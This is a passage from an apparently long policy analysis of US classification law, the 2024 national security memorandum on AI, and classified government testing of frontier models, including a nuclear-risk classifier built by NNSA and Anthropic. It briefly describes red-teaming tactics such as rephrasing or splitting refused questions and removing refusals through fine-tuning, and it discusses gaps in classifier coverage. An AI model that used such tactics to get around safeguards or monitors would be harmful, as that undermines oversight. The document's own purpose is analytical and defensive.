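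No official seems to have given a public account. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know whom Andreessen had met or how those people would remember the conversation, and that the administration's published policy was milder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed a related claim, that officials wanted to let only a few cooperative companies build AI. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard "anything like that", though he was not discussing the remark about mathematics.

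The investors also had a motive, since they were justifying their endorsement of Trump. They claimed to be defending small technology firms, but Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* doubts this because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology firms. If an official did say these words, the official was wrong about the history. The 1946 act did not make whole areas of physics secret, and physicists continued to publish research on the nucleus. Making AI research secret would also have required a new law.

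### What the law allows

President Obama's 2009 classification order generally does not cover private research. Advanced AI easily fits the order's category of scientific matters relating to national security, but the government must also own, produce or control the information, and a company's own work usually doesn't meet that condition. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, so officials cannot gain control of a company's discovery just by deciding that it is dangerous.

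A president could rewrite the order without Congress and drop that condition. But an executive order directs the executive branch, and an engineer at a private company has a duty to keep government secrets only under a signed agreement or a statute. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Court treated trade secrets as property, so a government that took over a developer's methods would probably have to pay for them.

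The nuclear statute does reach private discoveries, but only on its own subject. If a chatbot explained how to build a working warhead, the explanation could be Restricted Data even though no official had written it. The method used to train the chatbot would not be, however powerful the model. Other laws give the government partial control:

| Legal route | What it could do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
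| Contracts | Let officials classify research done for an agency and bind the staff who do it | The company has to agree, and its earlier private work stays its own |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and require reports from industry | It has no provision for classifying what a company knows |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive specified technology | Americans can still share it with each other, and published material is mostly exempt |
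| Patent secrecy orders | Silence an inventor who applies for a patent | A company can keep its methods away from the patent office |
| A new statute | Make a defined field of AI research secret from the start | Courts could strike it down as a restraint on speech or as too vague |

The executive branch has already used two of these routes on AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The department dropped the controls in May.

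Export controls could come closest to classification without a vote in Congress. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to that person's home country. If officials added certain training methods to the control list, a developer would need licences to share them with many of its researchers, or would have to deny those researchers access. The rule would restrict access much as a clearance requirement does, but Americans who knew the methods could still discuss them with other Americans.

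Officials can also pressure developers to restrict access to their models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to delay a broad rollout of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly objected that limiting access to the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk. These actions held back products but did not make the research behind them secret.

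Without a new law from Congress, the executive can classify its own intelligence and test results, and whatever a developer agrees to produce for it. It can also keep specified technology from foreigners, but it has no clear authority to make a developer's existing methods state secrets against the developer's will. Aschenbrenner's project would therefore need a new law or the companies' consent, and companies that depend on federal contracts and export licences may find it hard to refuse.

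Congress could extend the born-secret approach to AI, but it would first have to define what was secret. This would be harder than for fissionable material, which has a physical definition, because frontier AI research overlaps with statistics, chip programming and mathematics that undergraduates learn. The *Progressive* case left the constitutional question open, and judges in the Bernstein case treated source code as protected speech. A law limited to a narrow field would be easier to write and defend. The NSA's proposed clearance rule of late 2026 concerned such a field, AI codebreaking.

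### Objections and replies

A clearance requirement would exclude many AI researchers because they are not American citizens. The research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Researchers shut out of the work might take their skills to a rival country. Advocates can answer that few people need to know any one secret, and Aschenbrenner wanted Britain, Japan and South Korea inside the coalition. But his plan would put every researcher in a SCIF, which goes much further than guarding a few secrets. Most foreign staff could keep their jobs if the government protected only the details of a few discoveries, but not if it required clearances throughout whole companies.

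Tight security also slows research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against the strongest states would greatly slow safety research, along with capabilities research. Aschenbrenner replies that the country gains if every company accepts a 10 percent slowdown, though each resists slowing down alone because its competitors would overtake it. He writes that America would still have a lead with research at 90 percent speed, but would have none if the research were stolen. He adds that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, but one or two months would not.

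The 10 percent figure is illustrative and not based on any measurement. The larger doubt is whether a government would use its lead to proceed cautiously. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a state project would handle safety competently. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

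Other countries may also make the same discoveries. The senators behind the 1946 act expected this to happen in nuclear physics, and Horowitz argues that secrecy did nothing useful even there, because Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design anyway. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* discusses which step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and fairly easy to guard. According to the essay, the software that turns a language model into a useful agent presents no such obstacle. The essay also predicts that AI will become part of thousands of products, so a government could keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry.

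Aschenbrenner's argument requires secrecy to hold only temporarily. If AI research soon speeds itself up, as he expects, delaying China by a year could decide the contest. If progress is gradual, rivals catch up and the drawbacks of secrecy persist, much as invention secrecy orders have outlasted the reasons for them. Most of the disagreement about rediscovery is therefore about how fast AI will progress. Clearances also don't protect against compromised equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain could install Chinese sabotage tools in its own data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

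Effective secrecy would create a different danger. Jordan argues in a short forum post that if nobody could steal a trained model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others. A classified project would give that advantage to a few cleared officials and researchers. Aschenbrenner argues that private development concentrates power even more, in unelected executives, while soldiers, judges and legislators have long experience of restraining a government. But judges and legislators can restrain only what they know about. Senators who confirmed a project's director would know who was in charge, but they would still need access to the work to learn what the models could do.

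Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, also expects AI to transform the world within years, but he worries more about secrecy than about delay. He is the lead author of *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which a company automates its own research while the public sees only older and weaker models. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the same month, he argued that a small closed group would be more likely to miss signs that it was losing control of its systems, because outside scientists could not check its reasoning. He also argued that secrecy would give the group's leaders an opportunity to seize power. In October 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed in *Time* that developers tell the public when they see a major new capability, publish their reasoning about risks and the goals they train their models to follow, and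 protect whistleblowers.

Most of this is compatible with protecting what Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. A developer can keep its weights and training methods secret and still announce what its models can do. The two positions conflict when the capability itself is sensitive. If a test showed that a new model could break into military networks, the public would have good reason to know, but publishing the result would also let foreign spies learn which model to steal.

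## The October 2024 US memorandum and its two-way information sharing

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, set out which government agencies would test frontier models, which tests would be secret and who would receive the findings. President Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. It left developers in charge of their own work, and Biden did not try to classify AI research, whatever an official may have told Andreessen. His executive order of October 2023, which made developers report on their largest models, had called for such a memorandum.

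A presidential memorandum instructs agencies and places no duties on companies, so every test of an unreleased model depended on the developer's consent. Most of the memorandum is public, but it has a classified annex, which officials on the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) said was mainly about threats from adversaries.

### The administration's reasons

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he named three things that set AI apart from earlier technologies, including its speed and the uncertainty about its future. As an example of speed, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, and four years later Google DeepMind had published AI predictions for hundreds of millions.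 Some of the experts he consulted expected explosive progress within the decade and others expected a plateau, and he thought the government had to prepare for both.

The third was that private companies were leading the work. The government had paid for much of the early research in nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, which gave it direct knowledge of that work, but it had paid for little of the recent progress in AI. Sullivan thought this was mostly good, because taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of training. But it left officials responsible for the security consequences of a technology they did not control.

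Most of the memorandum is about getting the military and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. Sullivan argued that testing would help, because officials are slow to adopt systems they do not trust. He compared this to early railways, which could run faster trains once they had safety standards. He also warned that a rival with worse models could still gain an advantage by using them sooner.

### Who had to tell whom

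Section 3.3 of the memorandum contains most of the orders about information. Deadlines ran from the day of signing.

| From | To | What | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | AI Safety Institute | At least two frontier models for unclassified tests before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Developers | NSA | Models for classified tests of hacking ability | Capability to test in 120 days (21 February 2025) |
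| Developers | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Models for nuclear and radiological tests | Capability in 120 days; first evaluation in 180 days |
| Developers | Energy Department and others | Models for classified chemical and biological tests | Roadmap in 210 days (22 May 2025); pilot facilities in 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| AI Safety Institute | Developers | Feedback on risks and possible fixes | Before release |
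| Any agency, through the institute | Developers | Findings that a model could seriously harm public safety | No deadline |
| Agencies that test models | AI Safety Institute | Results of their evaluations | 30 days after each evaluation |
| Institute and Energy Department | President | Summaries of findings | 270 days, then yearly |

Biden left office 88 days after the memorandum, before any of the dated deadlines in the table. The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that this would leave much of the work to the next administration's discretion.

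### Tests of developers' models

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the developers' main contact in the government. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its own tests under the memorandum were to be unclassified and would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The memorandum told the institute to "pursue" tests of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation", which is weaker than an order to complete them.

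Other agencies would run the secret tests. The NSA was to build a rapid, systematic way of measuring how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to seek to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats. The memorandum describes its testing system in unusual detail:

- computers able to run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats;
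- automated tests, kept up to date, and an interface through which human experts could probe a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models quickly and securely into the facilities, including companies' proprietary ones.

The last of these would let the government check a model for itself instead of relying on what the company says. Questions sent through the developer's public service pass through the developer's computers, so testers cannot use it for classified questions. If the model runs inside a government facility, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. But the company has to hand over a copy of its most valuable property, so the legal arrangements mattered as much as the technical ones.

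The NNSA had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at a suitable classification level, so time spent on a dispute over the transfer would not have counted. The evaluation was to cover the model as supplied and, where appropriate, versions modified to perform better, for example by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Such modification can bring out information about warheads that the original model refuses to give.

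Chemical and biological testing was at an earlier stage. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute first had to agree on which classified evaluations were worth doing and in what order. They also had to ensure that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This is a serious risk because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and a secret government test of how well an AI model can design a pathogen could look much like banned work.

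The institute's tests covered models that were about to be released or already had been, but not those a company kept in-house. On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration would make the companies' safety commitments binding rather than leave them to "the whims of these CEOs". An official replied that talks with Congress about regulation were continuing and that the memorandum focused on the government's own commitments.

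Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, objected to the reliance on voluntary commitments. Its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum as progress but called the move to compulsory requirements vital. A memorandum to agencies could not impose such requirements. The reports demanded by President Biden's 2023 order were still compulsory when he signed the memorandum, but that obligation ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government again had to rely on voluntary reporting.

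### What the government would give back

Developers were to receive the institute's test results before release, while they could still fix problems, along with written guidance on testing for dangerous abilities and checking that safeguards worked. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the guidance had to build on a draft about misuse that government standards officials published in July 2024. Anyone could read such guidance, so it gave American developers no secret knowledge.

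The duty to give feedback covered only the institute's own, unclassified tests. The NSA and the NNSA did not have to give the developer feedback. They had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute would pass on a finding if it or another agency determined that the model could significantly harm public safety. A developer whose model did moderately well on a secret hacking test might therefore have heard nothing, even if the score would have helped it plan safeguards for the next model.

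The White House promised more than this. According to its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum directs agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" to keep their inventions secure. Sullivan repeated the promise in his speech and compared it to the help that other American industries already received. Such an arrangement would count as a two-way channel, in which a developer gives the government access or information and gets secret information back.

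The public text contains no such order. Section 3.2, on foreign intelligence threats, makes it policy to protect American AI from spies and to provide "appropriate Government assistance" to organisations outside the government where necessary. Its specific instructions are these:

- Within 90 days, White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help spot foreign threats to the AI industry.
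- Within 180 days, intelligence officials and other agencies were to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise them. They were then to take all appropriate steps to reduce those risks.
- The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to training techniques, improvements in algorithms or other proprietary insights.

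All three concern what officials would study or decide among themselves. "All appropriate steps" could include warning a company, but nobody had to do so. The memorandum also directs the NSA, the FBI and others to publish unclassified advice on known AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. The fact sheet also goes beyond the memorandum's public text by describing spying on rivals' operations against American AI as already a top priority. The public text orders only the review and recommendations.

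The classified annex may explain both differences. It mainly concerned adversary threats, so an order to brief companies about Chinese hackers would naturally go there. If the annex contained such an order, developers would have had to rely on the government's account of what they had been promised, and outsiders could not have checked whether agencies kept the promise.

AI companies appear to have wanted more from national security agencies than they were getting. In 2025, they were asking for easier dealings with the agencies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the agencies share threat intelligence with them. CSET accepted that some intelligence would reveal too much about its sources, but suggested that agencies could at least share what they had learned from running secure facilities. It proposed using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association,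 as a single contact for several developers. It also wanted companies to share information with the agencies, because companies see attacks on their own systems that agencies do not.

### Clearances

The memorandum mentions security clearances once, in a passage on hiring. It directs six departments, agencies or groups of agencies to use all their powers, "including expedited security clearance procedures as appropriate", to address the government's shortage of AI talent. A company engineer could get a faster clearance from this provision only by taking a government job.

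The memorandum did not give developers' staff clearances, speed up their applications or exempt them from needing a sponsor. It asked the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to consider the problems that classification and compartments cause for their use of AI. It also told officials to simplify procurement for companies with little government experience. That could help a developer win a classified contract, and its staff could then apply for clearances in the usual way.

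The institute was responsible for telling developers about dangerous findings, but if nobody at a company held a clearance, it could ordinarily share only an unclassified version of a secret finding. The memorandum also made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to work in the United States, though many of them could not have been cleared to receive classified findings.

### Reports to the president

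The memorandum required government agencies to report to the White House. At least once a year, the institute had to report on the safety assessments it had made or received, whether it thought any fixes were necessary, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The Energy Department had to do the same for its nuclear evaluations and recommend any corrective action needed to stop the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data.

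The memorandum also required seven departments and agencies to send the president a detailed report every year for at least five years, covering everything they had done under it and its annex. The NSA, the CIA and two other intelligence agencies were to contribute appendices. The Defense Department and intelligence officials also had to develop ways of warning each other when a contractor's AI system proved unsafe.

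None of these reports had to go to Congress. Sullivan said the administration wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, but the memorandum gave legislators no right to see test results. They could still call hearings or demand documents, provided they knew what to ask for. The memorandum did favour openness about the government's own use of AI. On the same day, the White House published a framework of rules for that use, which banned some applications. Departments also had to publish their own guidance where feasible.

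Civil liberties was the other main subject of criticism. A letter quoted by SpaceDaily, a news site, warned that national security agencies' use of AI risked perpetuating racial, ethnic or religious prejudice and entrenching violations of privacy. On the press call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One, a news site on military affairs, raised the high error rates of commercial AI tools. An official answered that the memorandum required classified testing "for this very reason". But the classified tests in section 3.3 measure whether a model could help an attacker. Judging whether a tool is reliable enough for an intelligence analyst was left to the agency that wanted to use it.

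### The Energy and Commerce agreement

Some of the machinery existed before Biden signed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department had its last signature on 22 August 2024. The two departments planned to announce it within 30 days, but did so only on 30 October, six days after the national security memorandum. It divides the work as follows:

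| | Energy Department and its laboratories | Commerce Department, through the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Leads, classified and unclassified | None |
| Chemical and biological tests | Performs classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss-of-control tests | Supports with expertise and computers | Leads unclassified tests |
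| Access to companies' models | Uses what Commerce obtains | Negotiates for both departments |

A developer could thus agree on terms with one civilian office, and the nuclear laboratories could then use the model. Sharing results in return was harder, because the Energy Department would "read-in" Commerce staff on classified findings only as necessary and appropriate, and only if they had clearances and a need-to-know. The institute, which spoke to developers for the whole government, might therefore know less about a classified result than the laboratory that produced it.

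The agreement creates no binding obligations and transfers no money, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It runs for five years, to August 2029, and rests on the departments' own legal powers, so it did not end with the national security memorandum. It seems to have been used, since CSET wrote in 2025 that CAISI and the national laboratories should "continue" their evaluations of chemical and biological risks with classified data. In August 2026 the two departments signed a separate agreement. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) describes it as a collaboration on quantum science, biotechnology and materials, and does not mention secret tests.

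### TRAINS and the first tests

The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency within the Commerce Department, presented it as a way to carry out the memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce. Members were to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and run joint exercises in which they attack a model to find its weaknesses.

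TRAINS connects government agencies and has no company members. It can still make the government less dependent on what developers tell it, because the laboratories' scientists can judge a plan for a pathogen or a warhead, which the institute's AI engineers do not know how to do. TRAINS continued after the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

The institute already had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements made in August 2024. It and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, two days too early to count towards the memorandum's target of two models. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which was released that December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits NSA and Homeland Security cyber specialists with helping on the hacking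 tests, and health and Homeland Security experts with helping on the biology tests. The testers gave OpenAI their findings before release, as the memorandum required.

The o1 test also shows how much results depended on what the developer supplied. The version OpenAI provided had trouble using software tools. The testers worked around the faults, but they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher on many of the tests and made no claims about any other version.

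Progress on the classified work is harder to follow because the memorandum did not require the NSA to announce its testing capability or anyone to publish the chemical and biological roadmap. The NNSA began nuclear evaluations of Anthropic's models, but it apparently lacked the means to do them as quickly as Biden had ordered. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, an undated federal grant notice, states that the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The agency had to split the grant of about $28.4 million between AI assessment and unrelated work on wildfires and radiation emergencies.

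The memorandum remained in effect for most of Trump's first 17 months back in office, but its definitions and much of its guidance for developers referred to the 2023 order, which no longer existed. In January 2025, Trump had also told officials to review everything done under that order. He rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which openly lists threat intelligence and help with vetting staff among what agencies may offer willing companies.

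## Classified tests of commercial models in the United States, 2024 to May 2026

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. President Biden's memorandum directing the agency to do such testing came six months later. Two years after the NNSA's tests began, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased, and had agreements with five developers.

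### How a classified evaluation works

An evaluation is classified if its questions, data, facility or results are secret. If the questions are secret, a copy of the model has to run on a secure network. A cloud company that already operates such networks can host the copy, so the agency does not have to buy its own AI chips and the developer does not have to hand its weights directly to officials. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed the NNSA's tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

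A network approved for Top Secret intelligence is not automatically approved for Restricted Data, which complicates testing models on nuclear questions. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data in June, also built with Amazon. The announcement came two years after the first tests of Claude, but weapons scientists could use such a facility to ask a model about warheads without the questions or the model leaving a secure network.

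The government's own experts write the questions. They can prepare a fixed set with a secret answer key, which produces scores they can compare across models. They can also red-team a model by improvising as an attacker would, for example by rephrasing a question the model has refused or splitting it into parts that look innocent. Red-teaming finds weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a question set, but its results depend on the testers' skill and patience.

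Grading a model's answers takes more knowledge than asking the questions. The grader has to decide whether an answer is correct, whether it would save a bomb maker any time, and whether the same information is already public. Much of it is. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes how a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. A model that can repeat what Phillips found adds little to the danger. The worrying answers are those that supply information missing from the public record, and only someone who already knows that information can recognise them.

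A company's staff may be unable to tell a real weapon design secret from a model's confident mistake. In its risk assessment of o1, its leading model of late 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department. Based on the parts of the problem its staff could assess, OpenAI still concluded that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

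There is also a legal risk, because an accurate warhead design that an uncleared engineer elicited from a model could be Restricted Data. The Princeton essay raises the question of whether the model itself could then be born secret. It suggests that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret if the developer can stop the model from communicating nuclear secrets. A developer can filter what users receive if it keeps the model's weights private, but it has almost no way to do so once it publishes them, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

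After the test, the agency decides how much to tell the developer. Preparing an unclassified version of the results for staff without clearances takes more than deleting a few sentences. If a model gives five possible answers to a question about warheads and the grader marks the third correct, anyone who sees the mark learns which answer is right, even if all five were guesses. The detailed feedback an engineer would want can therefore be as sensitive as the answer key.

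### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The NNSA's work with Anthropic began as a pilot that was due to run until February 2025. NNSA experts first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in a family of three, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Both models were already publicly available when the NNSA tested them, so the tests could not have kept a dangerous model from reaching users, although Anthropic could have restricted it afterwards.

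Anthropic disclosed the pilot to Axios in November 2024, seven months after it began. Marina Favaro, who led the company's national security policy, said that developers needed the government's expertise on certain risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called testing AI for nuclear and radiological dangers a "national security imperative". Anthropic did not publish the findings on Claude, which it considered too sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

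The tests let the NNSA learn about Claude without relying on Anthropic's account, but the public was told only that they had taken place. The later decision to build a safeguard is ambiguous evidence of what the tests found, since the testers might have seen something alarming or might only have wanted to be ready for stronger models.

### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began developing a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It flags conversations with Claude that may concern the development of nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

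The same physics governs reactors and bombs, so a filter that looked only for nuclear vocabulary would also catch students, doctors and power plant engineers. The NNSA knew which questions pointed towards a weapon, but its reasons were secret, so the engineers training the classifier could not be told all of them. Anthropic could not send the NNSA real conversations to label, because it had promised its users privacy. Anthropic described working around these limits on sharing information, rather than the engineering, as the hardest part of the project.

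The two sides solved it in stages:

1. NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation from one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
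4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the cycle.

A list of warning signs can be less secret than the knowledge behind it. For example, a customs officer can learn to stop a certain kind of valve without learning what it does inside a centrifuge. But the people who write such a list have to leave some signs out, and these may be the most revealing ones. Anthropic's engineers would have no way to judge how much the omissions weakened the filter, so they had to trust the NNSA. The NNSA also had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened on Claude's servers.

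### What the classifier's figures mean

In the test with artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of those about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier passed the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts as harmless.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying counts, but it is possible to work out roughly what they were. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. If harmful prompts made up a share *h* of the test, then 5.2 percent of *h* must equal the overall error rate of 3.8 percent, so *h* is about 73 percent. An Anthropic spokesperson gave the total as more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. A test of 316 would fit all the published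 figures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

By these figures, the test included about 85 harmless prompts and produced no false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 85, so the test does not establish that the true false positive rate is close to zero.

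The difference matters a lot in use because almost nobody who talks to Claude is building a bomb. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations along with about 1,000 harmless ones, and people or other software would have to sort through them.

The classifier produced no false positives in the test, but it did produce some when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. Real conversations proved "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic caught the mistake with a second tool that summarises many flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show they were harmless.

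There was also some evidence that the classifier worked. During routine checks, Anthropic's red team sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration because the red team did not know it was testing the classifier, but Anthropic did not report how many prompts the team sent or whether the classifier missed any. Professional testers may also write more obvious prompts than a careful spy would.

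A detection rate also applies only to the conversations that the classifier reads. Anthropic monitored "a percentage" of traffic and did not give the figure. If it was 10 percent, even a perfect classifier would catch only about one dangerous conversation in ten.

The NNSA had checked the labels in the artificial test, but only Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on real users, because their conversations stayed with the company. The agency, which had supplied the central idea of the safeguard, therefore depended on Anthropic to learn whether it worked.

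Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA, which a spokesperson told FedScoop they could easily do. Companies whose models had never been through the secret testing programme would then benefit from it. But a filter doesn't show what information the model contains, so a developer that used the same indicators would still need the NNSA to test its own model.

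### Work with OpenAI

OpenAI's early work with the national laboratories was about biology. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), which has a large biology programme, announced a joint study of how far frontier models might help or endanger biological research. Erick LeBrun, a Los Alamos scientist, said that the possible misuse of advanced AI in biology remained largely unexplored. The study involved wet labs, where people handle real materials. Unlike written tests, such work can test whether a model's good advice makes someone better at laboratory tasks.

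In January 2025, OpenAI announced a broader partnership with the national laboratories, which it expected to lead to joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI would provide cleared researchers to consult on safety. This removes one obstacle Anthropic's team faced with the indicator list, because a cleared researcher may be able to hear why a question is dangerous.

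Feedback can move much faster when the findings are not secret, as OpenAI's work with CAISI shows. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of tests on hacking, chemistry and biology, followed by a joint search for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the product was built, and kept testing it after release. The team reported two serious flaws to OpenAI as soon as it found them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By contrast, the nuclear classifier appeared 16 months after the NNSA began testing Claude. Secrecy explains only part of that gap, because patching software is a much smaller job than building a new safeguard. But CAISI could show OpenAI's engineers exactly what it had done, which the NNSA could not do with a question about warheads.

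Anthropic reported a similarly close relationship with CAISI and its British counterpart. It gave their testers extra information about how its safeguards were responding and was in daily contact with them at critical stages. Anthropic found that this sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and directions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified those partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

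NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of the work. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The new agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

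Officials who want to know the worst case need to test a version of the model that has no safeguards and answers as fully as it can. If an ordinary version refuses to explain how to break into a power station, the testers learn that the refusal works on their question, but not whether the model could give the answer. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, and a clever user might find a way around them. A separate test with the safeguards in place can then show how much protection they add.

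The figure of 40 in the announcement counts evaluations rather than models, and NIST did not break it down by developer or subject. NIST also did not report how many evaluations used classified questions or facilities, or how many led a company to change or delay a product. An outsider would need these details to judge the programme. The agreements "support" classified testing, which means they allow it, not that every model goes through it.

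CAISI has published some results elsewhere, including those of its unclassified test of o1 before release. One reason not to publish everything is the companies' wish for privacy. CSET suggests that the government may also want to keep rivals guessing about frontier capabilities for a while, so that officials have time to respond. But it sees strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive findings, because civil society could then respond too, and because too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. Publishing a total without results serves neither purpose well, because rivals learn that the Americans are testing and the public can't tell whether the tests find anything.

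### What officials can find out for themselves

CSET observed in 2025 that critical information about frontier capabilities was "siloed in private companies". Tests bring some of it out. An official who has watched a model solve a secret hacking problem no longer depends on the developer for that fact. But the method suits some questions much better than others:

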